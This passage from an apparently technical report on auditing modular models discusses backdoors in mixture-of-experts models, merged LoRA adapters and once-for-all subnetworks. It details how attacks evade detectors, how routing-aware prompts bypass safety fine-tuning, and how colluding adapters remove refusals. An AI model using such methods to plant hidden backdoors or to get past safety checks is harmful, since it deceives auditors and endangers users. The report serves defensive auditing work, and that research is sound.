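| Storing weights at lower precision | 99.0% | 5.90 |
| Changing how the model picks words | 98.0% | 5.64 |
| CROW, a specialised retraining method | 81.5% | 5.31 |
| Removing rarely used experts | 0% | 3.27 |
| Rerouting tokens away from rarely used experts | 18.0% | 5.30 |

They also ran BAIT, a program that scans language models for backdoors. All six backdoored models they tested scored below its alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because clean versions of OLMoE scored higher than backdoored ones.

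### Backdoors that depend on the routing software

In Zhao and colleagues' BadSwitch attack, the trigger restricts the router to a small group of experts that the attacker has prepared. They tested it on DeepSeekMoE, QwenMoE and the older Switch Transformer. The attack success rate was 90% to 100% on two classification tasks and 53% to 100% on two writing tasks.

Clean accuracy was less consistent than in BadMoE. QwenMoE's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 88.9% to 75.0%, which a careful buyer would probably notice. Zhao and colleagues tried two defences on the Switch Transformer. Deleting odd words from the input lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 26 percentage points, and retraining on clean data lowered it by 7 to 16.

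Wang and colleagues later tested a version of BadSwitch with ordinary routing software, which does not restrict the choice of experts. The attack success rate was between 0% and 15.7% in all 18 combinations of model and task. This was not an exact repeat, because they had to adapt the attack to some of their models, but the difference from the original results is very large. It suggests that an auditor could run the weights with standard software, find almost nothing, and pass a model that becomes dangerous with the supplier's own software. The auditor therefore needs to examine the routing code as well as the weights.

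In one run, Zhao and colleagues let triggered inputs use all eight experts in each part of the Switch Transformer, which is the same as no restriction. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 90% with the restriction. A backdoor can evidently work with ordinary routing if it was trained that way. The failures in Wang and colleagues' test probably happened because the attack relied on a restriction that was no longer there.

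### Images and discarded triggers

Routing can accidentally protect an image classifier from a backdoor. Some of the models that te Lintelo and colleagues studied process only the most informative pieces of an image, such as those showing the main object, so a trigger in a corner may never reach an expert. When 0.05% of the training images were poisoned, a square in the corner had an attack success rate of only 1.6% on V-MoE, a model with 14.7 billion parameters.

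This protection disappeared when the attackers took the routing into account. With the same share of poisoned images, the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time when they put triggers in the parts of the picture that the router tends to keep. The attackers needed access only to some of the training data, not to the router or the weights. Across four models and three types of trigger, clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points in the versions with the strongest backdoors. Pruning did not remove the backdoor unless te Lintelo and colleagues also fine-tuned the model.

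### Expert selection can change whether a model refuses

The choice of experts can also affect safety behaviour in a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) recorded which of Mixtral's 256 experts ran for 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. By this measure, 216 of the experts were used about equally for both groups. Siddiky then switched off five of the experts most skewed towards harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful ones. It refused or otherwise failed to help in 14 responses, down from 24 before the change.

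This is fairly weak evidence about those five experts. The model became more compliant on 18 prompts but less compliant on 8, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The experiment also included no comparison with five randomly chosen experts. In a second experiment, Siddiky chose the experts by their influence on the model's errors, and the number of restricted responses fell from 34 to 22. The two experiments started with different numbers of restricted responses, 24 and 34, and that difference is as large as the change produced by the first intervention. The second experiment is more convincing because 15 prompts changed in one direction and only 3 in the other.

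Siddiky concludes that refusal in Mixtral is distributed across many experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) report a similar result for three open models. Refusal was spread unevenly through each model, and the experts that ran more often on harmful prompts were not reliably the ones that mattered most. An auditor therefore cannot identify the important experts just from which ones run.

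In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that routing affects safety. They fine-tuned all the weights of OLMoE to resist three kinds of jailbreak, prompts that disguise a harmful request. This raised the share of harmless responses from between 10% and 47% to at least 99%. When they made the fine-tuned model process the prompts with the original model's choice of experts, the share fell to between 54% and 61%.

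Much of the apparent improvement had therefore come from sending harmful prompts to different experts. The original experts could still produce harmful answers if the model used them again. Liang and colleagues designed an attack that searches for prompts that avoid the repaired experts, and it succeeded 60% of the time against the fully fine-tuned model using prompts alone.

Their alternative is to repair the experts directly, first retraining the experts that jailbreaks use most while the router is frozen, then adjusting the router while the experts are frozen. With the original routing restored, the repaired model still gave harmless responses 94% to 96% of the time, and the routing-aware attack succeeded only 12% of the time. Restoring the repaired experts to their original values reduced harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts reduced them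 only to 92%. The repaired experts made up 10% to 15% of each layer's experts, so this result is compatible with refusal being widely but unevenly distributed.

A backdoor could behave like the unrepaired experts in the first version. Safety training might make the router avoid the backdoor without removing it, and a later change to the router could bring it back. Liang and colleagues did not test planted backdoors, but their experiment suggests a simple check in which any white-box auditor could restore the earlier routing and see whether the old behaviour returns.

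### Recording which experts the tests reach

The check that takes the least work is to log which experts run during ordinary tests. DeepSeekMoE has 1,728 routed experts, and an auditor can easily see whether each one has run. The auditor can also count the pairs that run together in the same layer. Each layer has 2,016 possible pairs, for a total of 54,432 in the model, and each token activates 15 pairs per layer. Larger groups quickly become too numerous to cover, but an auditor who controls the settings can use covering arrays to choose among them systematically.

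Ordinary text will probably leave some experts and pairs of experts unused. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), which presents a set of open research models, measures how often one expert runs when another is running. Most pairs had low scores, though the highest score rose from 0.38 in an early layer to 0.70 in a late one. An auditor should keep separate logs for code, mathematics, conversation and any other intended use, then add prompts that reach the missing experts and pairs. None of these studies measures whether better coverage finds more backdoors. Coverage alone would not have been enough to find BadMoE's backdoor, because its altered experts did nothing unusual without the trigger.

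### Testing without the rare experts

An auditor can also remove the least used experts, or make the router avoid them, and compare the model's behaviour before and after. Neither method requires knowing the trigger or which experts an attacker has altered. In Wang and colleagues' tests, removal stopped the attack completely but badly damaged the model, which shows that rarely used experts are not redundant. In OLMoE, the score for summarising conversations fell from 31.6 to 5.9.

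Rerouting did less damage. Wang and colleagues used 100 clean prompts to rank the experts by use, then blocked the 2 least used of the 8 experts in each Mixtral layer and the 8 least used of the 64 in each OLMoE layer. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 18% in Mixtral and to 0.5% in OLMoE. Accuracy on an unrelated classification task dropped from 74.8% to 56.3% in Mixtral and from 52.0% to 47.0% in OLMoE. This defence may be practical for models with many small experts, but an attacker who expects it could use experts that are selected more often.

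Rerouting is useful mainly when the auditor already has a suspicious input. If blocking some experts makes a strange response to that input disappear, those experts are worth examining. Without such an input, the model may behave normally whether or not those experts are blocked.

### Comparing routing on clean and suspect inputs

If a trigger steers tokens to particular experts, the routing records might reveal it. Wang and colleagues tested this on Mixtral with a news classification task. They assumed that the auditor had a trusted copy of the original model, and compared a backdoored version with one that had received similar but harmless fine-tuning. They measured detection by the chance that a backdoored case scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

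| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Change in the router's shares | 0.427 |
| Change in how often each expert runs | 0.494 |
| Change in the size of the experts' outputs | 0.883 |
| All three combined | 0.729 |

The two routing signals were useless for detecting backdoors. The size of the experts' outputs was much more informative, and it flagged 55% of the backdoored cases with a false positive rate of 1%. Adding the routing signals to it made detection worse.

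Telling triggered inputs from clean ones was harder still. The combined signal scored 0.576 and caught only 9% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate, probably because the trigger is very short. Averaged over the whole prompt, the trigger raised the altered experts' total share by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Even when every input contained the trigger, those experts ran less often than the typical expert, so they did not stand out in the totals.

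Another method, which groups inputs by the model's internal signals, worked reliably only when at least 10% of the inputs contained the trigger. It failed at 1% to 5%, so an attacker who used the trigger sparingly would evade detection by this method.

### Freezing the router and restoring experts

Freezing the router during fine-tuning prevents safety training from simply rerouting harmful prompts to other experts. It also lets an auditor confirm that the router's weights match an approved version. Prompts can still take different paths, however, because changes to earlier parts of the model alter the inputs to later routers. Freezing the router would not have prevented BadMoE, because Wang and colleagues never changed the router.

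A trusted copy of the original model is more useful. Wang and colleagues could always identify the two altered experts in their Mixtral tests by comparing the weights or the experts' outputs with those of the original. They could not tell from the size of the weight changes whether the alteration was malicious, because harmless fine-tuning changed the experts by about the same amount. But replacing the altered experts with the originals reduced the attack success rate to zero. The customer would lose any useful training those experts had received, but would not need to know the trigger or prove that anyone had planted a backdoor.

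## Adapters and merged models that pass alone and fail together

A single developer usually trains all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model together, but adapters often come from different people, who may never test them together. Users download adapters from hubs, websites such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish a model.

Recent attacks show that adapters or models that each refuse harmful requests on their own can stop refusing when combined. A hub that checks each upload separately can miss these attacks, and it has far too many uploads to check every combination. A company that deploys one known combination can test that combination directly.

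### What an adapter adds to a model

A language model contains many weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B. For an input h, the layer then computes

W₀h + (α/r) × BAh

where r is the rank (the number of rows in A) and α is a scaling factor. A reduces h to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output.

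For example, suppose r and α are both 1 and W₀ leaves its input unchanged. If A is the row (1, 2), it turns the input (1, 1) into 1×1 + 2×1 = 3. If B is the column (0.5, 0), it turns 3 into (1.5, 0). The layer outputs (1, 1) + (1.5, 0) = (2.5, 1).

Adapters are popular partly because they are small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072 in A and B combined, less than 1% as many.

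Only the product BA affects the model, so an auditor learns little by checking A and B separately. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in systems where several parties train a model together. The parties submit A and B separately, and nobody directly verifies the product.

### How merging works

A user can keep an adapter separate from the base model or add its update, ΔW = (α/r) × BA, to the original matrix. With two adapters, the merged matrix is

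W₀ + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are merge weights that the user chooses. Whole models that share a base can be merged with the same formula. The user subtracts the base model from each fine-tuned model to find what the fine-tuning changed, then adds the changes together. This method, called Task Arithmetic, needs no further training. Hugging Face already has more than 160 merged models derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models*.

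Other methods first adjust the changes so that they conflict less. TIES discards the smallest changes, picks the dominant direction for each weight and averages the changes in that direction. If three models change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the merged change is +0.4. DARE sets a randomly chosen share of the changes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Two DARE merges of the same models at the same settings can therefore differ, and if one passes a test, that does not guarantee that the other would.

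The order of operations matters too. If a program adds the A matrices together and the B matrices together before multiplying, it computes

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

Neither adapter contains the last two terms, so no test of a single adapter could cover them. An auditor should test the weights the merging program produces.

### Two harmless changes and a threshold

Merging adapters adds together their changes to the weights, but their effects on the model's behaviour don't simply add up. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever an internal score is at least 5. The base model's score is 10, and adapters P and Q each lower it by 3. The model still refuses with either adapter alone, because the score is 7, but merging both lowers the score to 4 and the model no longer refuses.

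| Adapters loaded | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Refuses |
| P | 7 | Refuses |
| Q | 7 | Refuses |
| P and Q | 4 | Complies |

Each adapter passes when tested alone, and neither result indicates that the pair will fail. Whether the pair fails also depends on the merge weights. If both weights are w, the score is 10 − 6w, so the model starts to comply when w exceeds about 0.83, and a test at w = 0.8 would miss the problem.

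Testing every pair is not always enough either. Suppose the score starts at 10 and three adapters each lower it by 2. The model still refuses with any two adapters, because the score is 6, but all three together lower it to 4 and the model no longer refuses.

Averaging models can also produce an unsafe result, although averaging P and Q would give a safe score of 7. Suppose a model refuses as long as one weight is above 1 or below −1. Models with weights of 2 and −2 both refuse, but their average has a weight of 0 and complies. Real networks have vast numbers of thresholds across many layers, so an auditor cannot predict how a merged model will behave from the behaviour of its parts.

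### Attacks that control every part

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) presents sets of adapters that look harmless and useful individually. A model with only one of them loaded still refuses harmful requests, but several open models complied at high rates when the right set was combined. The requests can be in ordinary wording, with no trigger in the input, because the combination of adapters acts as the trigger.

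Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue entry *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm* gives the example of one adapter for writing style and one for mathematics. It lists Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 as affected, in sizes from 2 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker has to supply every adapter in the set and persuade somebody to load them together.

MergeBackdoor (Wang et al., 2025) had similarly shown that several whole models that appear clean can form a backdoored one when merged. Chen and colleagues note that the attacker must control all the models, and that this line of work mainly concerned wrong labels and fixed outputs rather than harmful answers to free-form requests.

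In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the threat to harmful answers with an attack called TrojanMerge. They altered two models from each of three families and merged each pair, so their attacker also controls every part of the merged model. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Family | Originals alone | Originals merged | Altered models alone | Altered models merged |
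|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.9% | 26.3% and 29.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% and 1.9% | 3.1% | 23.3% and 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0% and 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.1% and 26.2% | 85.4% |

The merged models are clearly much more dangerous than their parts. Li, Zhang and colleagues also describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals, but this is true of only three of the six. The other three answered 3.6 to 23 times as many harmful requests as the originals, a difference that a hub with a basic safety test should notice. The altered models also scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower on a standard knowledge test.

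The attack's success depended on the merge settings, and Li, Zhang and colleagues reported the most harmful settings they found where these were not fixed in advance. The Llama 3 merge answered only 20% of harmful requests when they applied the combined changes at 0.4 of full strength, but the rate rose sharply at a strength of about 0.6. The Mistral merge answered 84.8% of harmful requests with a 60:40 split between the two models, and 46.9% with a 90:10 split.

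### An attack that controls one part

Chen and colleagues removed the attacker's need to control every part. Their attacker publishes one model without knowing which other models or merging method a user will choose. The backdoor takes effect only if the model has been merged and the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

They tested it on versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using 120 harmful requests. The attacker's model refused all of them, with or without the trigger. After a merge with one or two clean models, the attack success rate was between 85.8% and 95.8% across all three model families and merging methods. These figures count any reply without typical refusal wording as a success. A stricter automated judge, which counted only harmful replies, put the rate at 71.7% to 85.8%.

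Users also have a reason to merge the attacker's model, because it is unusually good at refusing ordinary harmful requests. Adding it to a merge of Llama models raised the score on a standard safety test from 73.8% to 83.3% and lowered the coding score by 6.7 percentage points. A developer who relied on that safety test would conclude that the merge made the model safer.

The attack is weaker when each model contributes only a small share. The next table compares two ways of merging the attacker's model with others: adding every model's changes at full strength and averaging them.

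| Models merged | Full strength, no trigger | Full strength, with trigger | Average, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 95.0% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 24.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 7 | 92.5% | 93.3% | 0% |

Averaging at least four models is therefore a fairly good defence against this version of the attack, although Chen and colleagues expect that an attacker could strengthen the backdoor to compensate.

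At full strength, the seven-model merge refused almost no harmful requests even without the trigger, although none of its component models complied with more than 4.2% of them. Chen and colleagues think the models' safety training interfered when combined. They did not repeat the merge without the attacker's model, so that model's contribution is unclear, but a merge may well lose its refusals without any attacker.

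| Attack | Parts the attacker must control | Trigger needed in the input? |
|---|---|---|
| *Colluding LoRA* | Every adapter in the set | No |
| MergeBackdoor | Every model | Yes |
| TrojanMerge | Both models | No |
| Chen and colleagues | One model | Yes |

Some backdoored adapters are dangerous both alone and in combination. *LoRATK* describes a backdoor adapter that an attacker trains once and then merges with many useful adapters. Each merged adapter keeps both the backdoor and the useful skills. Checking the backdoor adapter alone might find the backdoor, because it is already active before merging.

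### What a hub would have to test

Public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Suppose a hub has 100,000 and wants to test every pair. The number of pairs is

100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2 = 4,999,950,000

If each test takes one minute on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), testing them all takes about 9,500 GPU-years. One minute is enough to try only a short list of harmful prompts, so even then the results would be estimates rather than proofs.

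This calculation overstates the work because an adapter's update only makes sense for the base model it was trained on, so the hub can ignore pairs with different base models. If the 100,000 adapters were spread evenly over 100 base models, there would be 1,000 for each and 49,950,000 pairs to test. That would take 95 GPU-years, which a large company could afford. But real adapters cluster around popular models. If half of them shared one base model, the pairs in that group alone would take about 2,400 GPU-years.

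| What the hub tests | Number of tests | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Each adapter alone | 100,000 | 69 days |
| Every pair | 5.0 × 10^9 | 9,500 years |
| Every triple | 1.7 × 10^14 | 317 million years |
| Every pair with the same base, 100 equal groups | 5.0 × 10^7 | 95 years |
| Every triple with the same base, 100 equal groups | 1.7 × 10^10 | 31,600 years |

In other respects the calculation understates the work. It counts only pairs, but some users merge three or more adapters. It also assumes one test per pair, but merge weights can take any value in a range. Testing ten weights for each adapter would mean 100 tests per pair, which brings the 95 GPU-years back up to 9,500. No finite list of weights covers the whole range, although a fairly coarse one would probably have caught TrojanMerge, whose effect persisted over a wide range of strengths. Some users also choose negative weights,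 which subtract an adapter's changes from the model.

The hub's collection also keeps growing, and when a base model already has 1,000 adapters, each new upload for it adds 1,000 pairs, or about 17 hours of testing. At a false positive rate of 1%, testing all 49,950,000 pairs would produce about 500,000 false alarms.

Testing several adapters in one merge, or testing only a sample of combinations, could reduce the cost, but neither would amount to exhaustive verification.

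### What a deployer has to test

A company that builds a product from a base model and three adapters knows which adapters, merge weights and merging program it uses, so it has one configuration to test and can spend hours on it instead of a minute. It needs to repeat the test whenever it changes an adapter or a merge weight.

Letting users choose which adapters to use increases the work, but not necessarily by much. If the company lets them switch ten adapters on and off at fixed weights, there are 1,024 configurations, which take about 17 hours to test at one minute each. If users can also set the weights or load their own adapters, the company faces the same problem as the hub.

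It therefore makes sense for the deployer to check combinations. Hubs can still help by screening single adapters, because that work grows only in proportion to the number of uploads.

### Screening adapters by their weights

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues look for backdoors without running the model. A rank-r adapter's update acts along at most r independent directions, each with its own strength. A simple backdoor, which links a trigger to a fixed response, tends to concentrate the update in one direction. For example, the strongest direction accounts for 80% of the total when the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, but only 40% when they are 4, 3 and 3.

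The detector calculates this share and four other statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, then combines the 20 numbers into a single score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated it separately for three small language models, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. They then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model, and it classified every one correctly.

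That is a strong result for the backdoors in the test. But zero false alarms on 50 clean adapters is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%, or up to about 6,000 false alarms at a hub with 100,000 clean adapters. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two triggers as the calibration set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say an attacker who knows about the detector might spread the update over more directions, and they leave resistance to such attackers as an open problem.

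Lelle's results suggest that weight statistics may also transfer poorly between models. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, hidden instructions that try to take over a model. In the poisoned versions, a trigger phrase made the adapter label an attack as harmless. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a measure of how unevenly the adapter's changes were spread across the model perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones.

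On a 7-billion-parameter model, the statistic's score fell from 1.0 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poisoning did. The statistic also varied with rank, so a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A hub can read the rank from the adapter's files and could set a separate threshold for each rank, but it would need labelled examples to do so.

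### Screening adapters by their behaviour

Lelle also tested a behavioural check that puts various phrases in front of ordinary prompts and looks for those that change the adapter's answers unusually often. On 34 adapters, it separated poisoned from clean perfectly when some phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false positives. The same thresholds worked on the larger model.

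The check depends on choosing suitable phrases. One trigger cited a particular RFC, a type of internet standard. Citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor 96% of the time on average, but similar citations of other kinds of standard did so only 17% of the time. An auditor who tried every major standard except RFCs could easily have missed the backdoor. With a different trigger, one of the check's two statistics failed completely.

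*LoRAScan* takes a third approach and screens prompts while the adapter is in use. It monitors the r numbers that matrix A produces and looks for spikes at a few words of the prompt. It first processes 40 clean prompts to find the 5% of positions in the model where these numbers vary least, then monitors only those. In tests on 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts and wrongly rejected 3.4% of an equal number of clean ones. Monitoring a random 5% of positions led it to reject only 54.9% of triggered prompts.

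Preparation takes about 12 seconds per adapter, and each prompt takes about 0.03 seconds. The false positives are a bigger problem, because a service that receives a million clean prompts a day would reject about 34,000 of them.

| Check | Tested on | Backdoors caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 150 clean and 150 poisoned adapters | 100% | 0% |
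| Weight statistic (Lelle), smaller model | 34 adapters | 100% | 0% |
| Behavioural probes (Lelle), no phrase like the trigger | 34 adapters | 83–87% | 0% |
| Activation spikes (*LoRAScan*) | 24,950 prompts, 75 adapters | 98.5% of triggered prompts | 3.4% of clean prompts |

### Can these checks see a fault in a combination?

All of these tests used backdoors that already work in a single adapter. A fault that exists only when adapters are combined is harder to detect, because one adapter's weights and behaviour may not show what another will add. Promptfoo lists two checks of single adapters that *Colluding LoRA* evades. One is PEFTGuard, a classifier trained to recognise backdoored adapters from their weights.

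A hub or deployer could instead calculate weight statistics for the combined update, but the detector would need new calibration. The sum of two rank-16 updates can have rank 32, and Lelle's rank-16 threshold flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. Calibrating on harmless merges might solve this, but the fault might not produce the concentrated pattern that the detector relies on.

Behavioural checks are easier to adapt, since an auditor can run them on the merged model. Ordinary harmful requests would be enough to expose colluding adapters, because the merged model answers them.

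Monitoring for spikes seems the least suitable, because it relies on a trigger that produces an unusual signal, and colluding adapters need no trigger. It also requires the adapters to stay separate from the base model, because matrix A no longer exists separately after merging. A service that loads several adapters side by side without merging them could monitor each one, which might help with backdoors that need both a trigger and a particular combination of adapters.

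### Testing the merged model

An ordinary safety test should catch an attack that needs no trigger. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the altered merges answered 61% to 88% of harmful requests at the worst settings, depending on the model family and the merging method. At those rates, even 20 harmful requests would reveal the problem. The tester has to use the same merge weights as the final product, because the same models may refuse harmful requests at other weights.

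The same test can miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger. Chen and colleagues' merged Qwen model refused all 120 harmful requests without the trigger and complied with about 95% of them with it. Their Llama merges complied with 8% to 18% of untriggered requests, against 2.5% for comparable clean merges, but a tester without a clean merge for comparison might overlook the difference.

Chen and colleagues also tried BEAT, a detector that combines each incoming prompt with a known harmful request and measures how much the model's response changes. They scored it by the chance that it rates a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a clean one. The score was between 50% and 57% on the attacker's model alone, which is close to guessing, but between 94% and 100% on the merged models. This supports their advice to repeat backdoor detection after merging, even if every part has passed.

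However, BEAT detects a trigger when somebody uses it, and the experiment included triggered prompts. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot run the same test before release. Elsewhere, in the *LoRAScan* experiments, BEAT rejected between 3% and 94% of triggered prompts designed to bypass refusals, depending on the model.

An auditor can also disturb a model before merging it and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues prove that a model which is safe alone but unsafe after merging must lie no further from the boundary between safe and unsafe weights than the merge moves it. Such a model may also fail after other changes. When they compressed the attacker's Llama model to 8-bit precision, it complied with 72.5% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91.7% with it. A light round of fine-tuning had almost no effect, so testing one kind of disturbance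 is not enough. They did not report results for a clean model compressed the same way, which an auditor would need for comparison.

### Repairing a suspect adapter or merge

A user who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it before merging. On Chen and colleagues' Qwen model, removing the smallest 10% of weights reduced the merged model's attack success rate to zero. CROW, the retraining method that did little against BadMoE, did the same. Fine-tuning on 200 safe examples instead activated the backdoor in the attacker's model even without a merge.

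Fine-tuning after merging reduced the attack's success rate to 25% or less for all three merging methods. Pruning and CROW worked fairly well on Task Arithmetic and DARE merges but left the rate above 80% on TIES merges. These tests covered only one pair of models, so they do not establish which repair is best in general.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repairs an adapter's behaviour by comparing it with the trusted base model. The method measures the average difference between the model's internal signals for harmful and harmless prompts, with and without the adapter. Backdoored adapters shifted this difference more than a clean adapter did. The patch pushes the signals back towards the base model's pattern while the model runs. Preparing it takes less than 20 seconds and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

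The repair is only partial. Across five types of backdoor, it lowered the average attack success rate from 77% to 39% on one model, 74% to 40% on another and 78% to 50% on a third. Huo and colleagues tested single adapters, but the comparison could also be useful for merges because it uses the model that actually runs. A merge that had lost its refusals might show a large shift even if each adapter's shift was small.

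Another possibility is to choose the merge weights with safety in mind. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried an existing method that does this on their altered models, and it gave almost all the weight to one of the two models. They count this as a failure because the merge was not balanced. It may be acceptable to a user whose main concern is safety, since the result is close to a single model that the user can test.

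### Checking where adapters come from

Before testing a combination, an auditor should confirm that its parts are what they are supposed to be. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon propose two quick checks. One confirms that an adapter was made for the exact version of the base model in use. The other confirms that the adapter's update is not close to zero, since a near-zero update does almost nothing. Two of the four adapters they considered for a Mistral model failed these checks.

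The checks prevent wasted and misleading tests, though they are not designed to find malicious adapters. Including faulty adapters inflated the measured damage from merging by about 10 percentage points. Sound adapters can also cause damage, so a loss of skill after merging is weak evidence of an attack. A simple merge of four adapters that had passed the checks lowered a Llama model's score by 10.5 points in mathematics and 18.3 points in coding. At half strength, the merged model's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

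Provenance also includes who published each part. An attack that requires control of every part is less likely when the parts come from established, unrelated publishers. Different account names offer little assurance that the publishers are unrelated, since one attacker can open several accounts. Checking publishers also helps less against Chen and colleagues' attack, which needs only one untrustworthy publisher.

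### Testing combinations that people recommend

A hub can keep testing manageable by checking the combinations that people are most likely to use. Promptfoo advises starting with adapters whose documentation recommends using them together. An attacker with colluding adapters has to get users to load the right set, and recommending that set on the download page is an obvious way to do so.

If each of 100,000 adapters recommended three partners, the hub would have at most 300,000 pairs to test. At one minute each, that takes about 208 GPU-days, compared with 9,500 GPU-years for all pairs. The hub could test each pair at the recommended merge weights and at a few others. An attacker could instead recommend a harmful combination on a forum or in a video, so the hub should also test any combination that is popular with users.

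An attack like Chen and colleagues' works with partners the attacker did not choose, so the attacker does not need to recommend one. That makes it more dangerous, but it also means the hub does not have to find a particular partner to activate the backdoor. Merging each new upload with two or three popular clean models would probably be enough, though the hub would still have to detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

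## Models cut down or converted for each device

A company that puts a model on a phone or in a car usually makes it smaller first, by removing layers and weights or by storing its numbers less precisely. A model that passed an audit before these changes can misbehave after them.

### One network with 2 × 10^19 subnetworks

Training a separate network for every type of phone is expensive. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, trained a single image classifier from which a developer can cut a subnetwork to suit each device, with no further training. The classifier has five units, and the developer makes three kinds of choice:

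- the number of layers in each unit (2, 3 or 4)
- the width of each layer (three options)
- the kernel size of each layer, which is the size of the window it moves across the image (3×3, 5×5 or 7×7)

Each layer has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of width and kernel size. A unit therefore has 9² = 81 versions with two layers, 729 with three and 6,561 with four, or 7,371 in total. The choices in the five units are independent, so the number of subnetworks is

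7,371^5 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19

The network also accepts 25 image sizes, which raises the total to about 5.4 × 10^20 configurations. Checking every subnetwork at just one image size would take 1,000 machines about 690 million years at one second per subnetwork.

All these subnetworks share the same 7.7 million weights, because the smaller ones are parts of the larger ones. A shallower unit keeps the first layers of the full unit, a narrower layer keeps the most important channels, and a smaller kernel uses the slightly adjusted centre of a larger one.

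To choose a subnetwork for a device, Cai and colleagues first measured the accuracy of 16,000 random subnetworks on 10,000 images. They used the results to train a program that predicts the accuracy of the others, the vast majority of which nobody ever runs. They then used a table for each device to predict how long a subnetwork would take to run, and searched for the best predicted accuracy within the time limit. Collecting the accuracy data takes 40 GPU-hours, and developers can reuse the data for every new device.

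### A backdoor in one subnetwork

There is very little research on backdoors in these networks. The main study, and apparently the only one on once-for-all networks, is *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025). Its example is a self-driving car that switches between subnetworks as conditions change. In a storm the car drives slowly and can use a large, accurate subnetwork, while in clear weather it needs a faster one. An attacker might want a backdoor that works only in the subnetwork used in storms.

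When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a once-for-all network in the usual way, the backdoor worked in almost every subnetwork, so an auditor could have found it by examining nearly any of them. They then developed a training method that mostly confines the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork and others like it.

The tests covered two network designs and two sets of images, with six target subnetworks for each combination. The attack success rate in the target was above 90% in 22 of the 24 cases, and 75.0% and 80.7% in the other two. In the other subnetworks tested, it was usually close to chance. The exceptions included a case in which the smallest subnetwork had a success rate of 99.4%, although it was not the target.

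The study's experiments suggest that the auditor's task is much easier than finding a needle among 10 quintillion straws, the comparison in Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*. Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each of 12 poisoned networks and found between 4 and 67 with a detectable trace of the backdoor. On average, an auditor would have to sample 66 subnetworks to find one with a trace, and 250 in the hardest case. The press release calls a 66-fold increase in computation infeasible, but Cai and colleagues already run 16,000 subnetworks just to prepare for choosing one.

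However, 66 is probably too low for a real auditor. Oygenblik and colleagues knew the trigger and counted a subnetwork as detectable if its attack success rate was more than two standard deviations above the clean average of about 3%. In one of the 12 networks, this rule flagged 66 of the 1,000 subnetworks, yet none of the 1,000 gave the planted label on more than 8.5% of triggered images. An auditor who had to find the trigger would probably miss such a weak effect.

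A deployer can avoid this problem by testing only the subnetworks that the device can load. That means one test for a phone with a fixed subnetwork, or six for a car that switches between six. An attacker also has the most reason to target these subnetworks, since a backdoor in one that never runs has no effect.

### Networks that stop early

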